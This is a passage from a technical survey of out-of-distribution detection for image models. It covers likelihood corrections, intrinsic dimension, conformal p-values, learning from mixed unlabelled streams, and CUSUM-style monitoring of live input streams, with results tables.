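Li and colleagues multiply $C(x)$ by a constant that brings it to the scale of the likelihood, then add it to the score. This lowers the score of images simpler than the reference level, as a compressor would, but also of more complex ones. Above $n_0$ the term no longer acts like a code length, so Resultant is not a true likelihood ratio and is closer to a typicality test on complexity.

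| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | New prior only | Complexity term only | Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.235 | 0.897 | 0.341 | 0.992 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.572 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.712 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Of the two changes, the complexity term accounts for most of the improvement against SVHN, and the new prior accounts for most of it against MNIST. Some datasets remain difficult. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Resultant raised the AUROC against photographs of traffic signs from 0.395 to only 0.530.

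The results support the claim that Resultant does at least as well as the likelihood, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The argument holds only if $C(x)$ is, on average, at least as high for in-distribution data as for OOD data. In-distribution images vary in complexity, so their average is below 1. An OOD source whose images all need exactly $n_0$ patterns would average 1, so the term would favour the OOD images.

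### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use an image's local intrinsic dimension (LID), which is the number of directions in which the image can vary while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. A point on a circle in the plane has an LID of 1, because it can move only along the circle.

Their argument rests on the fact that probability is roughly density times volume. They illustrate it with a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians. The main one has weight $1-\delta$ and forms a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other has a tiny weight $\delta$ and forms a thin thread, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The volume around each centre, measured as probability divided by density, is proportional to

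$$\varepsilon^3\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the thread's peak density is ten times the sheet's, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread because its volume is ten thousand times smaller. This would explain how a model can give house numbers a high likelihood but never generate them.

LID can also substitute for entropy. In this example, the thread has one dimension fewer than the sheet, which lowers its entropy by $\ln(\sigma/\varepsilon)$, or 9.2 nats. The advantage of LID is that it can be estimated from the model at a single point. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues take the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent vectors to images and count the singular values above a cutoff. Each singular value measures how far the image moves when the latent vector moves slightly in one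 direction. They set the cutoff so that the estimates for training images match those of a standard nearest-neighbour method. For a diffusion model, they estimate how many directions point away from the high-density region and subtract that number from the total dimension.

The detector then applies two thresholds:

1. If the likelihood is low, flag the input.
2. If the likelihood is high but the LID is low, flag it as well.
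3. Accept the input only if both are high.

| Trained on | OOD data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: two thresholds | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

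These figures are somewhat optimistic. Many combinations of the two thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the reported area uses whichever combination detects the most OOD data. A user without OOD examples could not identify that combination. The measure also prevents the method from scoring below the plain likelihood, since one option is to set the LID threshold so low that it never flags anything. Adding the second threshold could therefore still worsen a user's results on SVHN, despite the reported ties.

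The method also works only if OOD inputs differ from ordinary ones in LID. In the Gaussian example, the model varies in all 3,072 directions everywhere, so the half-contrast images have the same LID as ordinary ones and pass both thresholds.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon change the entropy of the input instead of estimating it. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), adds more noise to images that look less like the training data:

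1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a network already trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting feature vectors.
2. For a new image, find $\lambda$, the highest cosine similarity between its feature vector and any stored one.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value, where $\alpha$ is 0.4 in the main experiments.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

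Let $P'$ and $Q'$ be the distributions of noisy in-distribution and noisy OOD images. If the OOD noise has a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, the main step in their proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \;\ge\; \frac d2\ln\left(e^{2H[Q]/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma_Q^2\right) - \big(H[P'] + \mathrm{KL}(P'\|P_\theta)\big).$$

The first term on the right is a floor on the average surprisal of the noisy OOD images, like the floor in the earlier noise experiments. The bracket is the average surprisal of the noisy in-distribution images. If the floor is higher than that average, in-distribution images get higher likelihood on average, whatever the OOD images look like. Kim and Yoon's Theorem 4.1 replaces $H[P']$ with the entropy of a Gaussian that has the same covariance, and allows random noise levels. The theorem assumes that the noise level doesn't depend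 on the image, but in SPEM it does.

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for familiar images and 0.8 for OOD ones. The OOD noise then has twice the standard deviation, and so $3{,}072 \times \ln 2 \approx 2{,}129$ nats more entropy. This is close to the 2,289 nats by which the 2018 Glow's log-likelihood was higher for house numbers than for photographs.

The next table gives AUROCs for a residual flow. In the noise-only variant, Kim and Yoon discard the image after measuring its similarity and pass only the noise to the flow. The last column uses $\lambda$ as the score, with no generative model.

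| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.0256 | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.0277 | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.6346 | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.8797 | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |

SPEM does far better than the likelihood, but similarity alone ties or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested. They acknowledge this and don't claim that SPEM is better. The noise-only results show that the detection comes from $\lambda$. With the image removed, the flow receives no information about it except the noise level, which $\lambda$ determines. The 3,072 noise values are enough to estimate that level to within about 1.3%, so the likelihood ranks images in nearly the same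 order as $\lambda$.

Kim and Yoon replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that gave an AUROC of about 0.76, to test whether the flow adds anything when similarity is less reliable. SPEM reached 0.816 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, but the plain likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so the noise removed much more information than it added here.

The results also depend on the feature extractor. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, SPEM's AUROC was 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152. Leaving out a step that clips unusually large features lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 0.936 to 0.847. SPEM also does poorly on changes that the extractor's features don't capture. On rotated MNIST digits, its AUROC was 0.618, compared with 0.620 for similarity alone. The noise experiments are useful evidence about what a flow's likelihood measures, but as a detector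 SPEM adds little to the similarity score.

### Treating one input as a batch

A single image contains 3,072 pixel values, which a test can treat as a batch of observations. Because these values all come from the same image, the batch has only one source, however mixed the stream is.

The typicality test misses the Gaussian source with variance 1.5 in the top half of the image and 0.5 in the bottom half, even in batches of ten thousand images, but a test that compares the right parts of the image can detect it from a single image. For an in-distribution image, the mean square of the 1,536 values in the top half is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.036. For the OOD source it is about 1.5, or 14 standard deviations higher.

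Wang and colleagues generalized the typical set test. Testing typicality in a latent space works if the model turns an in-distribution image into a sequence of independent, identically distributed values. They argue that a model trained on limited data can't be expected to do this, so they require only white noise, a sequence of uncorrelated values with unit variance. To produce one, they use an autoregressive model to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones, subtract the prediction and rescale the remainder. If the predictions are right, the remainders for in-distribution images are white noise. For an OOD image, the predictions miss some of the structure, so the remainders are still correlated.

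The test measures these with the Box–Pierce statistic,

$$Q_{\mathrm{BP}} = d\sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between remainders that are $l$ positions apart. If the remainders are independent and Gaussian and the sum covers ten distances, $Q_{\mathrm{BP}}$ averages 10 and exceeds 23.2 only 1% of the time. A true correlation of 0.1 at just one of those distances adds about 31. With a thousand distances, ordinary variation has a standard deviation of about 45 and would hide the same correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore include only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image, where they expect correlations to remain.

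They give an example that a typicality test always misses. The first two values of a sequence are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and every later pair repeats them. The mean square is exactly 1, the same as for a typical input, but values two positions apart are identical, so the white-noise test always detects the sequence. However, the white-noise test would mostly miss the source with different contrast in the two halves, because the values in that source are still uncorrelated.

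The table compares AUROCs for single images. All but the last column use a deep autoregressive model. The last column uses a linear one, which is equivalent to fitting a single Gaussian to the pixels.

| Trained on | OOD data | Low likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Compression ratio | White noise | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
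| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The success of the linear version casts doubt on the benchmarks, because a linear model cannot recognise a house number. The datasets must therefore differ in simple pixel correlations. Wang and colleagues then tried a harder comparison, CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it. The two datasets have a shared origin, which reduces differences in texture. The AUROC of the white-noise test fell to 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the linear one. It reached 0.84 when they applied the linear model to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct, so the test can respond to content if an earlier model removes enough of the ordinary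 structure.

*DisCoPatch* (2025) uses patches instead of pixels and combines them with batch normalization, which earlier sections showed can detect OOD data but is weaker when a batch is mixed. It fills each batch with patches cut from one image, so other images in the stream cannot dilute the batch statistics, but ordinary parts of the same image still can. If an unfamiliar object occupies a tenth of an otherwise ordinary scene, the patches form a mixed batch with an OOD fraction of 10%, and the average shifts by only a tenth as much as it would if the object filled the image. The approach therefore suits changes that affect the whole image, such as blur or sensor noise, better than a strange object in one corner.

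### Dependence between pixels and patches

Averaging works best with independent observations, which neighbouring pixels and patches are not. If $n$ patches have the same standard deviation $s$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, this variance approaches $\rho s^2$ instead of zero, so even an unlimited number of patches is equivalent to only $1/\rho$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 64 patches are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the limit is ten.

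Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. In this example, the true standard deviation of the average is 2.7 times the value for independent patches. A two-sided test designed for a 1% false-alarm rate under independence would therefore flag about 34% of in-distribution images. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't recover the lost power.

Real images seem to be strongly affected. By the earlier rough estimate, the surprisal of CIFAR-10 images under Glow has a standard deviation at least 30 times that of the Gaussian example. If each pixel value varied as much as a coordinate of that Gaussian, a photograph would provide only about three independent observations. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the predictable part of each pixel before testing, and look for remaining correlations instead of averaging surprisals.

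Patches from one image also differ from patches drawn at random from the whole training set. A photograph of a plane may be mostly sky, while one of a frog may be mostly leaves. A test against the pooled patches would flag both, just as a test against pooled data would flag the normal topic groups described earlier. The test should instead compare an image's patch statistics with the range found across individual training images.

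### Changes that no single input reveals

No method that scores inputs separately can compare them. In the earlier example of a batch that holds only handwritten 1s, such a method has almost nothing to detect.

If $q(x) \le c\,p(x)$ for every input, the probability that any single-input detector flags a draw from $Q$ is at most $c$ times its false-alarm rate. When only the proportions of familiar kinds of input change, $c$ is the largest factor by which any kind's share has grown. If 1s normally make up a tenth of the digits and the new inputs are all 1s, $c$ is 10, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags at most 10% of the new inputs. It reaches 10% only if all of its false alarms fall on 1s. A batch test that compares digit counts can detect this change far more easily, because ten independent draws from the usual mixture are all 1s only once in ten billion batches.

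## Finding the out-of-distribution inputs within a mixed batch

An operator still has to turn scores into a list of inputs to reject, which is difficult when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains 10 OOD ones, and a detector has 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 or 10 of the OOD inputs, but also about 50 of the 990 in-distribution ones. Only about 16% of the 59 or so flagged inputs are OOD. In general, with a false-alarm rate $a$ and power $b$, the OOD share of the flagged inputs is

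$$\frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)a}.$$

This detector would look excellent in a benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.99 if its scores are normally distributed with equal spread. At $\pi = 10\%$, 68% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% removes nearly all the false flags at $\pi = 1\%$, but it also reduces the power to 58%.

### Conformal p-values and false discoveries

The best threshold depends on the OOD fraction, which is usually unknown. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to set it from the batch itself. They first turn an anomaly score into a p-value. If $n$ held-out in-distribution inputs have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, an input with score $s$ gets

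$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

An in-distribution input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the probability that $p \le t$ is at most $t$. This holds for any score, even one from a poor model.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the $M$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/M$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Here is an example with ten inputs, 999 held-out scores and $\alpha = 10\%$:

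| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.120 | above 0.3 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the inputs ranked 1 to 4. These include the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false (zero if nothing is flagged). The procedure keeps this rate to at most $\alpha$ times the in-distribution share of the batch. The original proof assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share held-out scores, but Bates and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds.

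The guarantee is an average over many batches and held-out sets, so more than 10% of the flags in a particular batch can be false. In a batch with no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so at most 10% of such batches produce any flags. The guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs the procedure misses. With the detector from the first example and plenty of held-out data, the procedure would find about 51% of the OOD inputs at $\pi = 1\%$ and 82% at $\pi = 10\%$.

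With too little held-out data, the procedure can fail to flag anything. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.001 with 999 held-out scores. In a batch of 1,000 with $\alpha = 10\%$, the limit only reaches 0.001 at rank 10, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. A system that uses the same held-out set for months also carries that set's sampling error into every batch. With 999 scores, the true false-alarm rate at $p \le 0.01$ varies between held-out sets around 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that remain valid with high probability for a given held-out set.

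The more serious risk is that the familiar inputs in the stream no longer resemble the held-out ones. If a change in lighting raises all their scores, they get small p-values and the guarantee fails.

A test can clearly show that a batch contains OOD inputs even when their scores overlap too much with those of ordinary inputs for an ideal threshold to identify them. In Donoho and Jin's simulation, described earlier, higher criticism detected the presence of 1,000 contaminated scores among a million, but a list of all the scores above 3.5 would contain about 232 ordinary inputs and 72 contaminated ones.

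### Scoring each input against its own batch

A detector can also compare each input with the rest of its batch, without using held-out data. A simple version subtracts the batch mean from each coordinate, divides by the batch standard deviation and adds up the squares. If a fraction $\pi$ of the batch is OOD and those inputs form a cluster at distance $D$ from the in-distribution cluster, the batch mean lies $\pi D$ from the in-distribution cluster and $(1-\pi)D$ from the OOD one. At $\pi = 10\%$, the OOD inputs are nine times as far from the mean as the in-distribution inputs. The distances are equal at 50%, and above that the in-distribution inputs are farther from the mean.

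In raw pixel space, this score can fail even when OOD inputs are rare. In the earlier Gaussian example, the half-contrast images lie closer to the batch mean than ordinary images do. If the half-contrast images make up 10% of the batch, they score about 830 on average and ordinary images score about 3,320, so the score ranks the half-contrast images as the most normal inputs.

In *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore train a network to compare inputs in a more useful space. Their method, Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR), needs training data from several related distributions, such as the classes of an image dataset. Each training batch takes 80% of its inputs from one distribution and 20% from the others. In the main version, training moves the majority towards a fixed centre and the minority away from it, and an input's anomaly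 score is its distance from that centre.

The same picture belongs to the majority in some batches and the minority in others, so the network cannot rely on memorising which pictures are normal. It has to use the batch statistics, which it gets from its batch normalization layers. When Li and colleagues left these layers out of either training or testing, the detector did no better than guessing. Layer normalization, which treats each input separately, also gave an AUROC of 0.50 on handwritten characters, compared with 0.99 for batch normalization.

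The table gives the AUROC of this version of ACR at several OOD fractions. In the image tests, one class counted as normal and the other test classes as anomalies. The network traffic test used normal traffic from 2006 to 2010 for training and traffic from 2014 and 2015 for detecting attacks.

| Test data | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with added noise | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
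| Medical images of organs | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.763 | not given |
| Network traffic | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.591 |

Performance falls by less than three points between the lowest and highest fractions. On the network traffic, all ten other detectors scored below 0.5 because both the normal traffic and the attacks had changed since training. ACR can handle this drift because it compares inputs only with their current batch.

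These AUROCs are still too low to pick out rare OOD inputs well. Under normal approximations, an AUROC of 0.877 corresponds to about 50% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the batch of 1,000 with 10 OOD inputs, the detector would flag about 5 of them along with 50 ordinary ones.

ACR also needs a reasonably large batch. With exactly one anomaly per batch, its AUROC on the noisy CIFAR-100 images was 0.664 for batches of three, 0.779 for six and 0.848 for sixteen. Batches of three also have the highest share of anomalies, 33%, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their lower AUROC comes from that share and how much from having so few images to compare.

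The method assumes that most inputs in every batch are normal. Li and colleagues justify this with a bound on the probability of an anomalous majority, which is below 1 in 8 million for a batch of 50 at $\pi = 10\%$. But the bound requires inputs to arrive independently. If a camera breaks and fills a whole batch with unfamiliar images, the method has no normal images to compare them with. It would probably treat the unfamiliar images as normal and any remaining good images as anomalies. A plot of the network's output supports this inference, since the network centres whichever of two character classes is in the majority. The typicality test, by contrast, works best when the whole batch comes from one OOD source.

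### Estimating the OOD fraction

With an estimate of $\pi$, the fraction of out-of-distribution inputs in the stream, an operator would know roughly how many inputs to reject. Held-out data provide information about $P$, and the stream provides information about the mixture $R = (1-\pi)P + \pi Q$, but even knowing both exactly does not determine $\pi$. Suppose the stream is 10% $Q$ and 90% $P$, and let $Q'$ be an equal blend of $P$ and $Q$. A stream that is 20% $Q'$ and 80% $P$ has exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions.

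The data determine only the smallest possible fraction. Writing $r$ and $p$ for the densities of $R$ and $P$, it is

$$\pi_{\min} = 1 - \min_x \frac{r(x)}{p(x)},$$

where the minimum is over inputs that $P$ can produce. This equals the true fraction only if $Q$ contains no hidden share of $P$. One sufficient assumption is that some kind of in-distribution input never comes from $Q$. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study this problem and use an assumption of this sort to make the fraction identifiable.

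P-values give a simple estimate, which John Storey proposed in 2002 for false discovery problems. In-distribution p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5. If OOD inputs all have small p-values, the fraction is approximately

$$\hat\pi = 1 - \frac{\#\{m : p_m > 0.5\}}{M/2}.$$

If 460 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is 8%. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt M$, or 3.2 percentage points here, so estimating a fraction near 1% would take tens of thousands of inputs. The estimate also depends on the score. If low p-values mean low likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all images of house numbers will have p-values above 0.5, and a stream containing 10% house numbers would give an estimate of about −10%.

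Another option is to assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*, fit two Gaussians to a classifier's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any class) on unlabelled data. They treat the Gaussian with higher confidence as in-distribution and the other as OOD. The weights of the two Gaussians could be used to estimate $\pi$, although Sun and Wang use the fit to select training examples. If OOD inputs are rare, or the confidences of in-distribution inputs are skewed, the best fit may instead split the in-distribution inputs into easy and hard ones.

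### Learning from the unsorted stream

A detector can learn from an unsorted stream without knowing $\pi$. Suppose a classifier learns to tell the stream from known in-distribution data. The ideal classifier ranks inputs by

$$\frac{r(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which increases with $q(x)/p(x)$, the best possible score for this $Q$. The in-distribution inputs in the stream therefore do not change the ideal ranking for any $\pi$ above zero. A small $\pi$ only makes the ranking harder to learn, because the ratio varies less.

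Data-driven confidence minimization, from Choi and colleagues, uses this idea in a classifier that also has to recognise the familiar classes. It adds a penalty for confident predictions on all the unlabelled data. Only the penalty applies to OOD inputs, so the ideal prediction for them gives every class the same probability. On familiar inputs, the ordinary training loss also pushes the prediction towards the right class. With ten classes and the default penalty weight of 0.5, the ideal confidence is 70% on familiar inputs and 10% on OOD ones, provided each familiar input appears equally often in the labelled and unlabelled data.

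The theorem guarantees a separation between familiar and OOD inputs if the model comes close enough to its lowest possible loss, the two kinds of input are not near each other, and every input has one correct label. The guarantee applies only near the OOD inputs in the unlabelled set. In tests with four OOD datasets, the best variant wrongly flagged an average of 0.3% of familiar inputs for CIFAR-10 and 1.3% for CIFAR-100 when it detected 95% of OOD inputs. If those rates held for a batch of 1,000 with 10 OOD inputs, 76% of the flags would be correct for CIFAR-10 and 42% for CIFAR-100.

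The method did much worse when the OOD images came from unused classes of the same dataset. With half of CIFAR-100's classes treated as familiar, its AUROC was about 0.74, while a score that used no unlabelled data reached 0.76. Training on unlabelled images also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 71.8%.

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) introduces WOODS, a constrained optimisation method that flags as much of the unlabelled data as possible while limiting the classifier's error rate and the share of known in-distribution data it flags. Because the limit on in-distribution flags allows only a few of them, most of the remaining flags have to come from OOD inputs.

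Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead select likely OOD inputs before training a detector. Their method is SAL, for Separate And Learn:

1. Train a classifier on labelled in-distribution data and average the gradients of its loss.
2. For each unlabelled input, compute the gradient using the classifier's predicted label, then subtract that average.
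3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, using singular value decomposition.
4. Score each input by its squared difference in that direction, and select those that score above a threshold. The threshold can be the value that 95% of labelled inputs fall below.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled data from the selected inputs.

The method assumes that OOD inputs produce unusually large gradients and so determine the direction in step 3. The table shows results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and photographs of textures as the OOD data. The third column is calculated from the filter's two error rates. The last two columns give the share of OOD inputs that each final detector missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

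| OOD fraction | OOD inputs missed by the filter | Selected inputs that were OOD | Missed by SAL | Missed by WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 52% | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 68% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 22% | 81% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 94% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 26% | 99% | 5.9% | 6.7% |

At $\pi = 5\%$, nearly half of the selected inputs were in-distribution, yet the final detector missed only 5.8% of OOD inputs. This fits the ratio argument, because in-distribution inputs among those selected need not ruin the ranking. The second classifier is essential. When Du and colleagues used the gradient score directly instead, at $\pi = 10\%$, the average miss rate over five OOD datasets rose from 1.9% to 33.6%.

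None of these trials used a fraction below 5%. If the filter kept its 5% error rates at $\pi = 1\%$, only about 17% of the selected inputs would be OOD.

The main tests also drew the OOD images in the stream and in the final test from the same dataset. In another experiment, the detector was trained on CIFAR-10 mixed with random internet images and then tested on other OOD datasets. It missed 11.6% of textures and 14.8% of scenes, compared with 0.9% and 2.6% when the stream had contained the same kind of image. These methods therefore work best when OOD inputs of the same kind keep arriving.

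SAL did better than the earlier batch tests on one hard pair of datasets. When OOD images from CIFAR-100 were mixed into a stream of CIFAR-10 images, SAL reached an AUROC of 0.956 on single images, whereas the typicality test flagged only about 20% of batches made up entirely of 150 CIFAR-100 images. But SAL used class labels and had learned from CIFAR-100 images, and the typicality test did neither.

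### What the error bound for SAL covers

Du and colleagues bound both errors of the filter. With probability at least 0.9, the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly selects is at most

$$\frac{8\beta_1}{T}R^*_{\mathrm{in}} + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac dn}\right) + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the threshold, $R^*_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the lowest achievable classification loss, $\beta_1$ measures how quickly the gradients can change, $d$ is the number of model parameters, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs. The main term in the bound on missed OOD inputs vanishes if the stream's gradients differ enough from those of in-distribution data. The other terms grow at least as fast as $1/\pi$ as the OOD fraction $\pi$ shrinks, so halving $\pi$ requires at least four times as much data to keep them the same size. This resembles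 the sample-size law for batch averages.

Another theorem bounds the final detector's loss by the best achievable loss plus terms that depend on the filter's errors. Both theorems require the number of labelled inputs to grow at least in proportion to $d$. The experiments used 25,000 labelled images and a network with roughly two million parameters, so the bounds show which quantities matter but do not explain the low error rates in the table.

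### When early mistakes reinforce themselves

SAL selects its candidates once, using a classifier trained on clean labels, so it avoids the errors that can build up when a detector repeatedly updates itself with its own decisions. Suppose a detector flags scores more than two standard deviations above its current centre, then moves the centre to the average of the scores it accepted. If OOD scores are on average 2.5 standard deviations higher than in-distribution ones, the detector initially misses 31% of OOD inputs. When half the stream is OOD, the missed inputs raise the centre, and repeated updates increase the miss rate to 55%. When only 10% is OOD, the centre hardly moves.

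Sun and Wang's training has a similar loop. In each round, the classifier's confidence determines which inputs count as OOD, and training then lowers its confidence on those inputs and raises it on the ones it accepted. To reduce the risk of reinforcing mistakes, they first train a basic model, then select only inputs with confidence above the average of the high-confidence group or below the average of the low-confidence group. An in-distribution input wrongly treated as OOD can still become harder to recover.

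Test-time adaptation carries the same risk. Tent, one of the methods in Li and Shelhamer's 2026 experiments, makes the classifier more confident on each incoming batch, including any OOD inputs. UniEnt makes it more confident only on inputs that seem familiar and less confident on the rest. Sorting the inputs this way may help explain why UniEnt kept far more of its accuracy on the familiar classes in mixed batches than Tent did, but the sorting did not produce a useful detector.

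### Adding entropy or typicality

None of these methods for learning from mixed data uses the entropy of a batch or the typicality of an input under a density model. Sun and Wang use entropy in training, but they compute it from the classifier's probabilities over classes. Their entropy measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for one input, whereas batch entropy measures how varied the inputs are.

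Conformal p-values are the easiest method to combine with typicality because they work with any score. An operator would only need to compute the distance from the model's entropy for each held-out and incoming input. But in the 2026 flow results described earlier, CIFAR-10 photographs had the most extreme typicality scores, rather than house numbers. The photographs would get the smallest p-values, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would find few house numbers in a stream where they are rare. The procedure might work better with a score that places OOD inputs in the far tail, such as one that combines likelihood with intrinsic dimension.

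SAL could also work with a density model if the gradient of the surprisal replaced the gradient of the classification loss. This version would not need class labels, and it would resemble the score test from an earlier section, applied to one input at a time. It would still need testing, because a gradient score that works well for a classifier may not work well for a flow.

A third combination is to filter first and then run a batch test on the selected inputs. At $\pi = 10\%$, SAL's filter selected about 103 of every 1,000 inputs, and 68% of these were OOD. If the filter did not otherwise affect surprisal, their average surprisal would shift by 68% of the full difference instead of 10%. A typicality test would then need about 1/46 as many inputs. Because the filter keeps only about a tenth of the stream, the stream could be about a fifth as long. Filtering would also help an entropy estimate,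 because most of the selected inputs come from one source.

However, filtering also selects the most unusual in-distribution inputs, so even a clean batch would yield a group that looks unusual. The test's threshold would therefore have to be based on held-out inputs that had passed through the same filter.

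## Running a batch test on a live stream

To run a batch test on a live stream, an operator has to choose how many inputs to test at once and how often to repeat the test.

### Window length

The simplest approach is to test a window of the most recent inputs. The table below gives the chance, under normal approximations, that a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags the window. It uses the earlier Gaussian source with a 2% loss of contrast, which shifts surprisal by 1.55 standard deviations.

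| OOD inputs in the stream | Window of 20 | Window of 1,000 | Window of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One burst of 20 in a row | over 99% | 6% | 1.3% |
| Steady trickle of 2% | 1.3% | 6% | 80% |

A window of 20 nearly always catches the burst, and still catches it about 97% of the time if it is split evenly between two windows. But this length is almost useless against the trickle, because two thirds of these windows contain no OOD inputs. The window of 12,000 usually catches the trickle, but at one input per second it takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to fill, and the burst barely changes its average. The middle length does badly on both, so running a short and a long window side by side is better, even though it requires more tests.

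### Repeated tests and CUSUM

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs every minute raises about 14 false alarms a day. Overlapping windows don't change this average, but they bunch the alarms together because consecutive windows share most of their inputs.

To get only one false alarm a month, the operator has to lower the rate per test to about 1 in 43,000. This raises the threshold from 2.6 to 4.2 standard errors, so the windows must be about 2.2 times as long to keep 80% power. Locating such an extreme threshold also takes far more held-out batches than the 50 that Nalisnick and colleagues used.

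The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, does not need a fixed window. Let $z_t$ be the surprisal of input $t$, measured in standard deviations from the held-out mean. The test keeps two running sums, one for inputs that are too surprising and one for inputs that are too likely:

$$S_t^+ = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k), \qquad S_t^- = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}^- - z_t - k).$$

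The detector raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold $h$. For in-distribution inputs, $z_t$ averages zero, so subtracting $k$ at each step pulls both sums back toward zero. If the mean shifts by more than $k$, one of the sums starts to climb. Neither sum can fall below zero, so a long in-distribution period does not offset later evidence of a shift.

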